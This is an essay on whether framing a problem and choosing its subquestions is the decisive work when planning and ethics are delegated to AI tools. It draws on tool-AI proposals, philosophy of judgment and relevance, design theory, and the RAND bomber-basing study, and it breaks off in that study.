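# Is choosing the questions the hard part? Framing and subquestions when strategic and moral reasoning is divided among AI tools

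## What the claim says, and why it matters for AI tools

People answer a question like whether to go to war, or how to ration medical care, by breaking it into smaller questions, answering those, and combining the answers. Several researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence would like AI to do much of the answering while people keep control of the larger question. They would limit AI to being a tool that helps society work out its strategy and ethics.

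One objection to this plan is that the decisive work is defining the problem and choosing the subquestions. Doing that well takes a broad understanding that restricted tools are supposed to lack, and whoever does it builds value judgments into the result. If this is right, people will either get less out of the tools than they hope or give the most influential part of the job to the kind of general system they meant to avoid.

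The objection applies most clearly to a *bounded tool*, such as a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A bounded tool answers a specified kind of question from the inputs its user supplies, and its makers do not intend it to have broad understanding or goals of its own. But the best-known proposals for tool AI differ a lot in how bounded their tools would be.

### How general a tool may be

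"Narrow" and "non-agentic" are different restrictions. A narrow system covers one task or field, while a non-agentic system does not pursue goals in the world, however broad its knowledge. A chess program is narrow, but within chess its goal is to win. A system that gave honest probabilities on any subject would have no goal, but it would not be narrow.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, make the difference explicit by dividing agency into three ingredients, each a matter of degree: the range of actions open to a system, its goal-directedness, and its intelligence. They argue that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they fear, so removing any one would deal with most ways of losing control. Narrowing a system limits its intelligence, while their own proposal limits its goal-directedness and range of actions without limiting its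 intelligence.

The oldest of the proposals restricts the task. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, pictured advanced AI as a growing collection of services instead of a single artificial mind, and called this Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. He meant it partly as a description of how AI was already developing and partly as a pattern for developers to follow for safety. Sotala (2020), in a glossary entry, defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results from bounded resources in bounded time. This doesn't limit what the system may know. Drexler's favourite illustration is translation, where the input and output are just text, but a really good translator would draw on history, chemistry, sport and human motives. General ability then comes from the collection as a whole, a point Drexler (2019) also makes in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for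 a talk that January. Together, the services cover the space of possible tasks, including the task of building new services.

On strategy, Drexler argues that a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so people can use its suggestions and still make the decisions themselves. The AI would list options with their projected costs, benefits and risks. Since people's preferences may not fit on one scale, it would compare options by Pareto criteria, dropping an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. He expects senior decision makers to want to keep their authority in any case.

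The objection would focus on omitted options, because people cannot choose an option they are not shown. Drexler partly addresses this. For engineering design, he proposes models that predict human approval and disapproval, trained on news, history, law, fiction and moral philosophy, partly so that designers do not overlook important considerations. These models would have a bounded task but nearly unbounded subject matter. He was more cautious about AI research itself, where he expected that defining new search spaces (the sets of possibilities that an automated search explores) would depend on human insight "for some time to come". He later judged, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, that his abstract model still fitted quite well, though language models were far from anything he had anticipated.

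In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) instead locates the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He wants governments to close the "gates" to such systems, partly through hard caps on computing power. He calls what remains Tool AI. This includes both narrow systems and general-purpose ones that compete with ordinary human performance, provided that people have guaranteed control. The chapter *Engineering the future* even allows smart and general "oracles" that only answer questions, as well as composite systems whose parts all fall well short of AGI. The condition is that people stay centrally involved and do not delegate the key decisions.

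Aguirre also thinks existing systems are already reasonably good at understanding a question and what it would take to answer it, which is a large part of what tools lack according to the objection. He concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to keep a very general and capable system from becoming autonomous, and he mentions oracles that avoid questions about action as one possible remedy. That remedy would make the system much less useful to a strategist, whose question is "what should we do?"

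Bengio and his co-authors propose the most general of these systems. Their Scientist AI combines a world model, which generates theories to explain observations, with an inference machine, which estimates the probability of any answer to any question. It has no goals and keeps no memory between queries. They suggest that a version specialised in one science may be enough for most research in that science, but they treat specialisation as an extra restriction.

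The design also includes a way of choosing questions, at least in science. The system samples a candidate experiment, then a theory that bears on it, then an outcome that would follow if the theory were true. From many such samples it learns to estimate an experiment's expected information gain:

gain(e) = H(T) − E[H(T | outcome of e)]

Here H(T) is the current uncertainty about which theory T is correct, and the second term is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, after experiment e. Suppose two theories are equally likely. An experiment for which both predict the same result yields no information, while one that separates them perfectly yields one bit. A generator then learns to propose experiments more often the more information they would yield, and people decide which to carry out. The expected gain is an instance of the *value of information*, which is how much learning the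 answer to one question is expected to change one's view of another. So a system without goals could, in this sense, pick its own questions. But the calculation has to specify what the information is about, which here is a set of theories about data that people have supplied.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that is closer to everyday reasoning. A Predictor gives the probability that a statement is true in a given context. A second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements relevant to the query, and the Predictor judges these in turn and averages over them. For a mathematical conjecture, the intermediate statements might sketch a proof. Any agency a user needs comes from ordinary, auditable code around the Predictor. A person or that code must still write the query before the Explainer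 can break it up.

### The long reflection

The choice of questions would matter even if people used AI tools only for public works and medical budgets, but some philosophers have a much larger project in mind. In a passage of *The Precipice* (2020) quoted in *What is existential security*, Toby Ord proposed that humanity proceed in three phases. It would first reach a condition in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low, then hold a "Long Reflection", and only then work to achieve its potential. *For A Deep Reflection* opens with a passage in which Ord describes the Long Reflection as a time to consider at leisure what people truly desire and which possible future would be best.

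The idea is to find out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps, such as spreading to other stars. The entry *Long reflection* collects estimates of how long this might take, including "thousands or millions of years" from the writer Wei Dai and "perhaps... a million years" from the philosopher William MacAskill.

Tool AI and the long reflection fit together. Aguirre holds that humanity as a whole should decide whether to ever build more sovereign systems, and the closing chapter of *Keep the Future Human* leaves that option open once there are strong safety guarantees and a meaningful global dialogue. Ord proposes the same order of events on a larger scale. Aguirre also expects AI tools to help with the dialogue. He imagines a system that combines the views of millions of residents so that a person could talk with a city, but someone would still have to decide what to ask.

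The objection is stronger here than in engineering, where a client usually supplies the objective. People reflecting on ultimate values have no client, and part of their task is to find out what counts as a benefit. If nobody raises a consideration, they may make an irreversible decision without it.

### Framing, splitting and combining

"Choosing the questions" covers more than one act, and the difference matters for judging the objection.

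*Framing* is deciding what the problem is: whose decision it is, which options are open, which outcomes count, and over what period. Once the frame is fixed, *splitting* replaces the question with a set of subquestions. *Combining* turns their answers into an answer to the original question, using a *combining rule*. The subquestions and the combining rule together form a *decomposition*. The *decomposer* is the person or system that chooses the subquestions, and a *solver* is a person or system that answers one.

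In an invented example, the council of a river town asks whether a flood wall would be worth its cost over the next fifty years, compared with doing nothing. An analyst splits this into two subquestions, what the wall will cost and how much flood damage it will avoid. Engineers answer 40 million and 50 million. The combining rule is to subtract cost from benefit, which leaves 10 million, so the town should build.

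Then someone from a village downstream points out that the wall will push water onto the village's land. The engineers estimate the damage at 15 million. The sum is now 50 − 40 − 15, a net loss of 5 million.

At the next meeting, a resident asks about moving the exposed houses uphill. That would cost 25 million, avoid the same 50 million of damage, and send no water to anyone else. Relocation is 25 million better than doing nothing and 30 million better than the wall.

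The engineers answered every subquestion correctly each time. Their figures stayed the same between meetings, and only the list of questions they were asked changed.

Relocation was missing because the frame contained only two of the three options. It is harder to tell whether the frame also explains why the downstream damage was missing. If the council meant to count only the town's own losses, the frame excluded the village, and including it would mean changing a moral view about whose losses matter. The council would then need to debate what the town owes its neighbours. If the council meant to count everybody's losses, the frame already covered the village, and the analyst left out a subquestion when splitting up the problem. The remedy would then be a better hydrologist. The original list of two subquestions looks the same in either case, so the list alone doesn't show which remedy is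 needed.

The rule for combining the answers can also decide the outcome by itself. Suppose the downstream damage were 5 million instead of 15 million. Simple subtraction would then give the wall a net benefit of 5 million, but a council that refuses to leave any neighbour worse off without compensation would still reject it, given the same answers to the same subquestions.

In the example, "What will the wall cost?" is close to a *self-contained* subquestion, since an engineer can answer it without knowing what larger question it serves. "Have we forgotten anything?" is not self-contained at all. The question about downstream damage is a *crux*, because its answer could change the conclusion.

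### The argument in numbered steps

Set out in full, the objection runs:

1. In strategic and moral reasoning, the decisive work is choosing the questions, that is, framing the problem and splitting it.
2. Choosing them well takes *general understanding*: the ability to judge what bears on a question, from any field, without a list supplied in advance.
3. Bounded tools lack general understanding.
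4. So people, or a more general AI system, must choose the questions.
5. Whoever chooses the questions brings their own values into the result.

Step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3 alone. Step 1 makes the conclusion important. Without it, the conclusion might be true but trivial. The list also leaves out combining, which is a gap, since changing the combining rule affected the result in the flood wall example.

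In the strong version of the objection, framing is most of the work and the rest is comparatively routine. In the weak version, framing may be only a small part of the work, but bounded tools cannot do it. The two versions can imply very different limits on how much tools speed up the work. If choosing the questions takes a fraction *f* of the total time and tools make everything else instantaneous, the whole job can go at most 1/*f* times as fast. That limit is 1.25 times if *f* is 80 per cent and 20 times if *f* is 5 per cent, which is still consistent with the weak version.

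"Most of the work", however, could mean most of the hours or most of the influence on the verdict. The council left out relocation in a moment, without noticing, while the engineers may have spent a year on their estimates. Framing therefore took almost no time but had an enormous effect on the verdict. Someone could accept the strong version on one measure and reject it on the other, and only the measure in hours supports the arithmetic about speed.

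### What would count as evidence

To test whether choosing the questions is decisive, one would hold the answers fixed and vary the list, then hold the list fixed and vary the answers within their margin of error, and compare how much the conclusion changes. The flood wall example cannot settle this, because its answers are correct by stipulation. In the first round, a cost overrun of more than 10 million, a quarter of the budget, would have reversed the verdict without any change to the list. Cases in which analysts rejected the question they were given and reached a much better result would support the strong version. Evidence against it would include competent people reaching the same conclusion from different lists, or a record of bad decisions that had the right list but the wrong numbers. Stories of brilliant reframing should count for somewhat less, since people retell them more often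 than stories of sound estimates.

The premise that choosing good questions depends on general understanding gains support if specialists regularly miss considerations that generalists catch. Some philosophers have also argued for it from the nature of relevance. It loses support if a checklist, or a calculation of information gain over a set of candidate questions, works equally well. It also loses support if people can divide a problem successfully when none of them sees the whole of it, as experiments in "factored cognition" have tried to show.

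Bounded tools lack general understanding almost by definition, but the actual proposals largely do not confine AI to bounded tools. Drexler's services may have any amount of knowledge about the world, Aguirre allows general oracles, and the Scientist AI would take questions on any subject. An objector to these designs needs a different premise, that a system without goals chooses questions badly even when its knowledge is broad. The original premise holds for a toolbox of strictly narrow systems, unless the tools together can do what none can do alone. One test is whether linked narrow tools ever raise the missing question, such as the one about the village or the relocation, that nobody built any of them to ask.

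"People, or a more general system" may not have to choose the questions for each case, because a statute or a standing checklist can fix them in advance. But somebody wrote the checklist, perhaps decades earlier and for other problems, so the relevant evidence is how well old lists work on new cases. If a general system chooses the questions instead, that would defeat a plan whose safety depends on keeping every system narrow, though a plan that depends on keeping systems free of goals could allow it.

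To test the role of values, one could give the same facts to people with opposed commitments and ask each for a list of subquestions. The premise is supported if the lists differ in line with those commitments and the conclusions vary with the lists. It is weaker if the lists converge, or if pooling them removes most of the difference. The test must also separate values from ignorance, because an analyst may leave out the village out of indifference or because they never looked at a map. Telling the analyst about the village is a fair way to find out, since someone who made a mistake will add the subquestion, while someone who made a value judgment will explain why it does not belong.

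## Arguments that choosing the questions takes general understanding, and the replies

Most of the support for step 2, the premise that choosing questions well takes general understanding, comes from philosophers and planners who were asking how anybody applies a rule, notices what matters, or sees that a situation calls for moral thought. They were not writing about AI tools. Some of their arguments suggest that a narrow system could not choose good questions. Others show that the chooser needs values, or only that no method can guarantee a complete list of questions. People can't guarantee a complete list either, so this last point doesn't count against machines in particular.

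### Kant: no rule for applying rules

Kant, in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, separates knowing rules from judgment, which is telling whether a particular case falls under a rule. Instructions for judgment would be further rules, and their user would again have to tell which cases they cover. Adding more instructions would only repeat the problem, so at some point a person has to see that a case fits without a further rule. Kant concludes that people can practise judgment but cannot learn it as they learn rules. A physician, a judge or a ruler may know the rules of the profession well enough to teach them and still apply them badly.

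Kant's argument about applying concepts also holds for planning. Suppose the river town's council, after overlooking the village downstream, adopts a rule to always ask about everyone the project affects. Someone has to decide who counts as affected. Another rule could define this as anyone whose land takes extra water, but then someone has to decide whether an inch of water once a century is enough to matter. Each definition helps but leaves the council with another decision to make.

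The regress seems sound, but it doesn't count against bounded tools in particular, because it applies to every rule, including the rules of addition. A pocket calculator adds correctly without a further rule for applying those rules, because its circuits carry out the steps. So the regress has to end in something other than consulting a rule, but a mechanism as narrow as a circuit can end it. Judgment in Kant's sense is also different from breadth. His physician needs judgment within medicine, and could have plenty of it there while having none about law or war.

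Kant also leaves some room for training. He says that examples sharpen judgment and that some people err from lack of practice rather than lack of talent, although he thought no school could supply the talent. A program that learns from many examples is getting practice of a sort. How much its judgment improves is an empirical question, and experimenters have begun to measure, for instance, how well small language models split problems for larger ones. The regress shows only that no written procedure can guarantee its own correct use. It gives no reason to think that the chooser needs broad knowledge or values.

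### Fodor and Dennett: anything may be relevant

The philosopher Jerry Fodor came much closer to the premise. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he asked how far the mind consists of modules, specialised systems that work largely on their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Modularity of Mind* lists nine features of a module from his book. The important one here is "informational encapsulation", which means that a module cannot draw on what the rest of the mind knows. In a familiar optical illusion, two lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them and found them equal, because vision does not use the measurement. A bounded tool is limited in much the same way, since it works from the inputs its user supplies.

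Fodor thought that the senses and language were modular. He contrasted them with "central" systems, which form beliefs and make decisions (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jerry A. Fodor*). He modeled the central systems on science, where any established fact may turn out to bear on any hypothesis. Botany could constrain astronomy, for example, if somebody found the connection. He therefore called belief *isotropic*. He also called it *Quinean*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, because the support for each belief depends partly on how it fits with all the others.

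The decision about the flood wall could depend on where a protected fish breeds, or on a change in mortgage law. If a tool's makers fixed its inputs before anyone considered the fish, the tool cannot detect that this information is missing.

Fodor argued in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) that adding more modules would not get around this, because even a fully modular mind would need something to send each problem to the right module. A module for detecting cheats is useful only if something has first recognised a situation as a social exchange. Whatever does that must also look at many other kinds of situation, so it is less specialised than the module it serves. The same difficulty arises for a set of AI tools. A hydrology program could calculate the damage to the village, but somebody has to think of running it.

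Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) illustrates the difficulty with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. It finds the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew this but didn't infer that pulling out the wagon would bring the bomb out as well. Its designers therefore build a second robot that deduces the implications of its actions before it acts. The bomb goes off when this robot has just proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The third robot sorts implications into relevant and irrelevant, and it is still listing the irrelevant ones when its bomb explodes.

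Dennett calls this the frame problem, a name that has little to do with *framing* a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains the narrow sense, which is the problem in logic of describing what an action changes without also writing out a great many formulae about what it leaves alone. Philosophers usually mean a wider problem, which Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, describes as the difficulty of explaining how thinking systems adapt to what is relevant in a given context. An intelligent system has to ignore most of what it knows without first examining each item.

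More accurate predictions would not solve the problem. Dennett imagines that the deducing robot has perfect probabilities for all the detectable effects of its actions. One is the 0.997 probability that the bomb will stay on the wagon, but there are countless others, such as the near certainty that the room will contain no live elephants. The robot still has to find the probability that matters, and the user of a flawless forecasting tool would face a similar task.

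Dennett also borrows an example from the computer scientist John McCarthy that is close to framing in the ordinary sense. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Someone proposes walking upstream and using a bridge. This answer is annoying in a puzzle, because people familiar with puzzles know that the boat is the only way across, but at a real river it might be the best one. The wording of the problem does not settle whether it is a puzzle or a real crossing. The council that left out relocation had the same trouble.

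Fodor's critics can reply that he set the standard too high, since even people could not choose questions if it required surveying everything that might matter. In *Relevance* (1986), Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson objected to treating science as the typical case of central thought, because scientists may spend years on a hypothesis while a listener understands a sentence almost at once. People manage with shortcuts that often work. Dennett accepts much of this. He points out that intelligent people overlook large and obvious flaws in their plans, and suggests that they stay out of trouble partly by remembering lore and checking their progress often.

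But a shortcut has to suit the case. Dennett discusses programs that rely on stereotypes of familiar situations to determine what to attend to and what to assume. These programs do well while events follow the stereotype or a variation that the designers anticipated. Otherwise they typically cannot recover, whereas people can fall back on some deeper understanding. Those programs are more than forty years old, but the point still applies to a bounded tool with a fixed list of questions. The tool is most likely to fail in an unfamiliar case, where a missing question is also most likely to matter.

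A more ambitious reply comes from Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars, who doubt that anyone has shown the problem to be insoluble. They ask whether the supposed obstacle is a combinatorial explosion or just a very large number of propositions, and they think computer science has ways to deal with either. *Global workspace beats frame problem* (2010), a post on the blog Conscious Entities, objects that the set of propositions is infinite, since a robot can deduce endless trivial facts about how often a trolley's wheels will turn. This is a good objection to searching a list, but a weaker one to the "global workspace" that Shanahan and Baars favour. In that design, many specialist processes monitor a shared display and each reacts when something relevant to it appears, so no process has to go through the irrelevant facts one by one.

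The best case for a collection of narrow tools is that each could raise questions from its own field. A tool for fisheries law could react to the words "flood wall" without understanding floods, and so raise a question that no engineer would have asked. Human general understanding may also come from many narrow parts. *Moderately Massive Modularity* describes a spectrum of views about how much of the mind is modular, with Fodor's near the minimal end. If the views at the other end are right, the collection might have general understanding even though each tool is narrow. But it would still raise no questions about subjects for which nobody had built a specialist, and something would have to decide which of the many questions it did raise deserved the council's time.

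This argument supports the premise more than any of the others. It shows that a good chooser of questions needs access to knowledge from many fields and a quick way to bring up the relevant parts. It does not show that one mind must hold all the knowledge, or that the chooser needs values of its own, though relevance always depends on somebody's purpose. How quick the search must be depends on the time available. Dennett says that a creature that needed a million years to solve a problem would not be intelligent, but some philosophers expect the long reflection to take about that long. That would leave time for a much slower search for considerations than a robot next to a bomb can make, though not an endless one.

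### Herman and McDowell: seeing that there is a moral question

A person can know every relevant fact and not notice that there is a moral question. Barbara Herman (1985), in *The Practice of Moral Judgment*, raised this as a difficulty for a common picture of Kant's ethics. Kant's test is, roughly, whether everyone could act on the principle behind a proposed action. But the person has to describe the action before testing it, and may leave out what matters. If someone takes a stranger's bicycle and thinks of this only as hurrying to catch a train, the test will show nothing wrong.

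Herman answers that people bring "rules of moral salience" to the test. They learn these rules through their upbringing and use them to recognize which features of a situation, such as an injury or a deception, need moral attention. In the terms used here, the rules supply the questions but do not settle what to do.

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, doubts that any set of rules could capture this ability. In one example, a person misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. The person could have dwelt on how good the party would be, but someone who knows how to live sees the friend's trouble as the salient fact. McDowell holds that in such cases the competing attractions are "silenced" rather than outweighed, so they do not count as reasons at all. He also holds that the person could not write down a ranking of concerns that always gave the right result, because sooner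 or later following it would seem wrong even to its author. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, the view that morally relevant considerations resist codification is prominent.

McDowell also argues that moral judgment takes broad understanding. Suppose that kindness were just attention to other people's feelings. A person with only that ability would go wrong whenever the important fact was that somebody had a right that should be respected even if doing so upset someone else. Knowing what kindness really requires therefore also takes the ability to recognise what is fair. Since any moral consideration can turn up alongside any other, McDowell concludes that the virtues are aspects of a single ability. If he is right, two programs could report accurately, one on feelings and the other on rights, without settling which report should decide the matter.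 This is a problem for combining the answers as well as for choosing the questions.

One of several replies to the claim that tools cannot do this work starts from McDowell's own use of Wittgenstein. A pupil taught to "add 2" continues correctly to 1000, then writes 1004 and 1008, sincerely believing he is going on as before. No finite number of correct steps could have ruled this out beforehand. McDowell takes the example to show that even arithmetic depends on a shared human sense of what counts as doing the same thing, and he insists that ethics is no worse off. But people leave addition to machines, so dependence on shared human responses can't by itself make a task unsuitable for them. Ethics differs from addition in that people often disagree about the next step.

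McDowell observes that pupils pick up a moral outlook from a few instances and some talk about them, without hearing a universal formula. So an ability can be learned even if it cannot be codified. He attributes the pupils' success to a common human nature and shared forms of life, which a machine does not have. His argument does not settle whether a very large number of examples can make up for this.

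Another reply is that one can understand an outlook without sharing it. McDowell himself says that making sense of a person's action requires us to "share, or at least comprehend" what the person finds salient. An anthropologist may accurately predict what will shock a religious community without being shocked. Drexler's proposed models of human approval would make similar predictions for engineers, and a tool could report what people with different outlooks would notice about the flood wall.

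This reply seems to me mostly right

A tool could choose questions by modelling what people find salient, at least for ordinary decisions. Somebody's values have to determine what stands out, but the tool doesn't need to hold them. This works less well for the long reflection, which aims partly to find considerations that current outlooks miss. For example, a model of what most educated Europeans found salient in 1700 would have included little about the suffering of animals.

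### Rittel and Webber's wicked problems, and Simon's architect

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, went further in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They argued that in social planning, defining the problem can't be separated from solving it. If poverty is a problem of low income, the natural remedy is money; if it comes from a lack of skills, the remedy is training; and if it comes from a weak regional economy, the remedy is investment. Whoever states the problem has therefore already chosen a direction for solving it. Rittel and Webber called such problems "wicked", in contrast to "tame" ones like finding a checkmate in five moves.

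They concluded that a planner who wanted to state a wicked problem completely would need an inventory of every conceivable solution, since each raises questions of its own. They also concluded that, because the evidence usually fits several explanations, planners tend to choose the one that suits their view of the world. Nobody could make a complete inventory, so the first conclusion shows only that a formulation may always be missing something. The second conclusion is stronger, and it supports step 5, that whoever chooses the questions brings in their own values.

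Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, gave a very different account in the same year in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon 1973). He agrees that an architect designing an original house has no definite test of success and no full list of options. The materials could include ice or camel hides. But the architect never has to face all of this at once. The client mentions the size of the family and a budget, and the task then reminds the architect of other things to settle early, such as the style and the number of storeys. Thinking about the house leads to a floor plan and a structure, the structure leads to utilities among other things, and the utilities lead to heating. At that point the architect recalls or looks up what the heating has to do, for example keep the rooms at 70 degrees when it is −5 outside, and the problem in hand is by then quite well defined.

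Simon models this as two alternating mechanisms. A problem solver works on the small problem at hand. A "noticing and evoking" mechanism recognises familiar features in the work so far and retrieves related knowledge, which changes the problem. The problem being solved at any moment is well structured, although the task as a whole is not. Simon thinks the same is true of chess, where choosing a single move may be a well-structured problem but the opponent's replies keep changing the task. He sees no real boundary between tame problems and wicked ones.

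He acknowledges that architects who work like this tend to neglect interactions between the parts and may undo an earlier solution without noticing. Some appropriate criteria never occur to them. The order of work also affects the result, since an architect who starts with the façade will produce a different house from one who starts with the rooms. How someone splits a problem can therefore affect the outcome, even though nobody made a decision about values.

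Simon's account makes choosing questions much less mysterious, but the task still takes breadth, because his mechanism depends on a very large memory of potentially relevant information. He says the programs of his day mostly lacked this. His other main example, the design of a British battleship, shows how people can divide that memory among themselves. According to Sir Oswyn Murray, an official he quotes, some fourteen departments helped settle the details and resolved their conflicts at round-table conferences. Nobody had to be an expert in everything, but the officers who drew up the first schemes needed good general knowledge of gunnery, signalling, navigation and much else, so that the experts would be likely to accept the result. The Sea Lords had also already framed the problem for these officers by asking for a battleship.

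Simon takes a middle position on whether structuring is most of the work. He repeats an argument he had made with Allen Newell that if all the difficulty lay in structuring a problem, people who faced several similar tasks in a row would find only the first one hard. Yet he grants that much of the effort goes into structuring problems and only a fraction into solving them afterwards. This gives some support to the strong version of the objection, if work is measured in hours. Reed (2016) returned to Simon's thesis after four decades of further research in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, and concluded that the same principles cover all problems but apply differently as problems become more ill structured.

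Rittel and Webber's work suggests a reply to the architect example. They stressed that an attempt to solve a wicked problem has lasting consequences, so planners cannot freely learn by trial and error. An architect who notices a mistake in a plan can redraw it, but if planners notice one after a motorway is built, the city has to live with it. Simon's process is therefore most reassuring when mistakes can be found while the plan is still on paper.

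Another remedy is to produce many frames and compare them. If each of ten independent frames has a 30 per cent chance of including some consideration, the chance that all ten omit it is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3 per cent. That figure depends on the frames being independent. If the people or programs producing them share a blind spot in one case out of five, the chance of a miss rises to about 22 per cent, and adding more frames cannot bring it below 20 per cent.

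Comparing the frames might seem to need a master frame, which would bring back Kant's regress. Often it does not, because one can work out the verdict under each frame and see whether it changes. With the original figures for the flood wall, in millions relative to doing nothing, the results are:

| Whose losses count | Relocation not considered | Relocation considered |
|---|---|---|
| The town's only | Build the wall (+10) | Relocate (+25) |
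| The town's and the village's | Do nothing (the wall comes to −5) | Relocate (+25) |

The council has to settle what it owes the village until relocation is added to the list of options. It can then postpone that question, because both moral views favour the same option. Sometimes the verdicts will still differ, and the comparison will show people what they disagree about without resolving it. Some frames may not even share a scale for comparing them.

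If Rittel and Webber are right that a problem's formulation and solution develop together, the plan for tool AI needs adjusting in any case. People would have to keep revising the questions as the tools' answers came in, rather than fixing the questions at the start.

### Broad knowledge without goals

Fodor and Dennett give some reason to think that choosing questions takes broad knowledge. Even if it does, a plan that allows general systems as long as they have no goals could still give the work to a system like the Scientist AI of Bengio and his colleagues. A system can answer "What have we overlooked about this wall?" without wanting the wall to be built.

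One objection is that relevance depends on a purpose. The bomb on the wagon matters because the robot needs its battery intact. But a system can take a purpose as an input without having it as a goal. The General Problem Solver, the early program Simon uses as his model, required a description of the desired state before it could start. Similarly, an architect has to know what the client wants but doesn't have to want to live in the house. This is harder when the clients don't know what they want. A system that assisted the long reflection would have to work from several candidate purposes, and people would have to decide which ones to give it.

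Another difficulty, suggested by Dennett's robot with perfect probabilities, is that a system that only answers queries leaves its user to choose them, however much it knows. To help much with framing, it must bring up things that nobody asked about. The Explainer in Bengio's later design does some of this, but only after someone else has written the query. A user could widen the query to ask for missing options and affected parties. This would make the system more useful but also more influential, because people who receive a long list of considerations may not look for others.

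Removing goals therefore addresses the fear that a system will steer people towards ends of its own, but not the fear that its training data, or the people who rated its answers, have left the village off the list. It also does not replace the feedback that Simon's account relies on. His robot corrects its picture of the world when its actions have effects it did not predict. A system that never acts can learn of such effects only if people act and report what happened.

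## The RAND air base study of 1951 to 1954

The usual example of experts who succeeded by changing the question comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force in the early 1950s. RAND's 1954 report supports only part of the usual story, in which the Air Force asked how to build its bomber bases overseas and RAND's analysts asked instead how the bombers could survive a Soviet attack.

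Colonel Harold Maddux, the Air Force's assistant for bases, requested the study, but accounts of what he asked differ. Albert Wohlstetter, who led the study, recalled to the Historical Office of the Office of the Secretary of Defense (1986) that Maddux wanted to know the best way to base the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the force that would carry out a nuclear attack. Zarate and Sokolski (2009), in *Nuclear Heuristics*, a sympathetic collection of Wohlstetter's writings, write that the question was how SAC should base itself *overseas*. If Wohlstetter remembered correctly, the question already allowed for keeping the bombers at home, and the team only had to divide it into good subquestions. If the question was about overseas bases, the team also changed the frame by adding the option of basing the bombers at home.

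Wohlstetter had studied mathematical logic and worked in wartime manufacturing. At first he thought the problem was a dull exercise in logistics, but after a weekend he decided that it contained almost every question he had about a bomber force.

### How the question changed

The first difficulty was range. Most of the force would be about 1,600 B-47s, medium jet bombers that could reach a target about 1,750 nautical miles away and return. Even the nearest bases in the United States were 3,300 nautical miles from the Soviet industrial heartland. The Air Force therefore planned to move nearly all its medium bombers abroad once a war began. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) started from this plan.

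They judged each base by four distances: to the targets, to a good point of entry into Soviet air defences, to its source of supplies, and to the places from which Soviet forces could attack it. The first and last conflicted, because a base near its targets was also near the enemy. Under the Air Force's plan, Soviet light bombers could reach a third of the overseas operating bases, and medium bombers could reach all of them without refuelling. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and one medium-sized atomic bomb could destroy or seriously damage at least 80 per cent of the aircraft standing in the open on most bases.

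The team also had to consider how the Soviet Union would attack. Wohlstetter told the OSD Historical Office that official planners expected a huge attack straight over the pole, mainly against cities and industry, with about five hours' warning. He asked what Soviet commanders would do if they wanted to catch the bombers on the ground. He reasoned that Detroit could still be attacked the next day, but the bombers might be gone by then, so it would make sense to go around the radar and hit the bases first.

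In the introduction to his collection with Sokolski, Zarate places this idea mainly in a follow-up study that the team finished in 1956. He adds that the team did not originally set out to examine deterrence. The famous question of how to deter a surprise attack by ensuring that enough bombers would survive it therefore belongs mostly to the second study. In the first, the team asked which system could destroy a given set of Soviet targets at the lowest cost while its bases were under Soviet attack. In a later report, RAND described the work it began in 1951 as a study of the strike force's effectiveness under atomic attack, which makes the later question sound like the original one.

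### Four ways to base the bombers

Wohlstetter and his colleagues compared four systems. In two, the bombers would operate from overseas bases during a war, either close to the Soviet Union or farther back. In the other two, they would operate from the United States and refuel on the way, either from tanker aircraft or at overseas bases. A bomber would spend only two or three hours at a refuelling base near Soviet territory.

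The cost of refuelling in the air rose steeply with range, because each additional tanker added less range than the one before. Extending the B-47's reach to 3,600 nautical miles tripled the cost of the system, and extending it to 5,200 multiplied it by ten. A refuelling base on the ground added only about 15 per cent to the three-year cost of a bomber wing. In a summer campaign to destroy 80 per cent of a set of industrial targets, the air-refuelled system cost 3.2 times as much as the ground-refuelled one.

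The team then estimated losses on the ground. If the Soviet Union committed 120 bombs to destroying SAC, a mass attack on the United States could eliminate 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers. If the crews had enough warning to fly the bombers away, the loss would be less than 20 per cent. Most overseas bases would have too little warning for that, and a small number of bombs there could eliminate most of the aircraft that had survived the attack at home.

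Shelters, radar and fighters could partly protect the overseas bases. Whether they were worth the money depended on whether cost was measured per bomber bought or per bomber that survived to fight. One package of defences raised the cost per bomber bought by 30 per cent but cut the cost per surviving bomber by 35 per cent, which implies that it doubled the proportion of bombers surviving (1.30 ÷ 0.65 = 2).

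Even with such defences, the advanced overseas bases did worse than home bases with ground refuelling. They came second if the Soviet Union attacked the force with 30 bombs and 200 aircraft. If it used 120 bombs and 400 aircraft, the advanced system became about as expensive as air refuelling. The intermediate bases did worst, because their bombers had to fly farther than those at the advanced bases and were nearly as vulnerable. Wohlstetter and colleagues therefore recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and refuelling them on the ground overseas.

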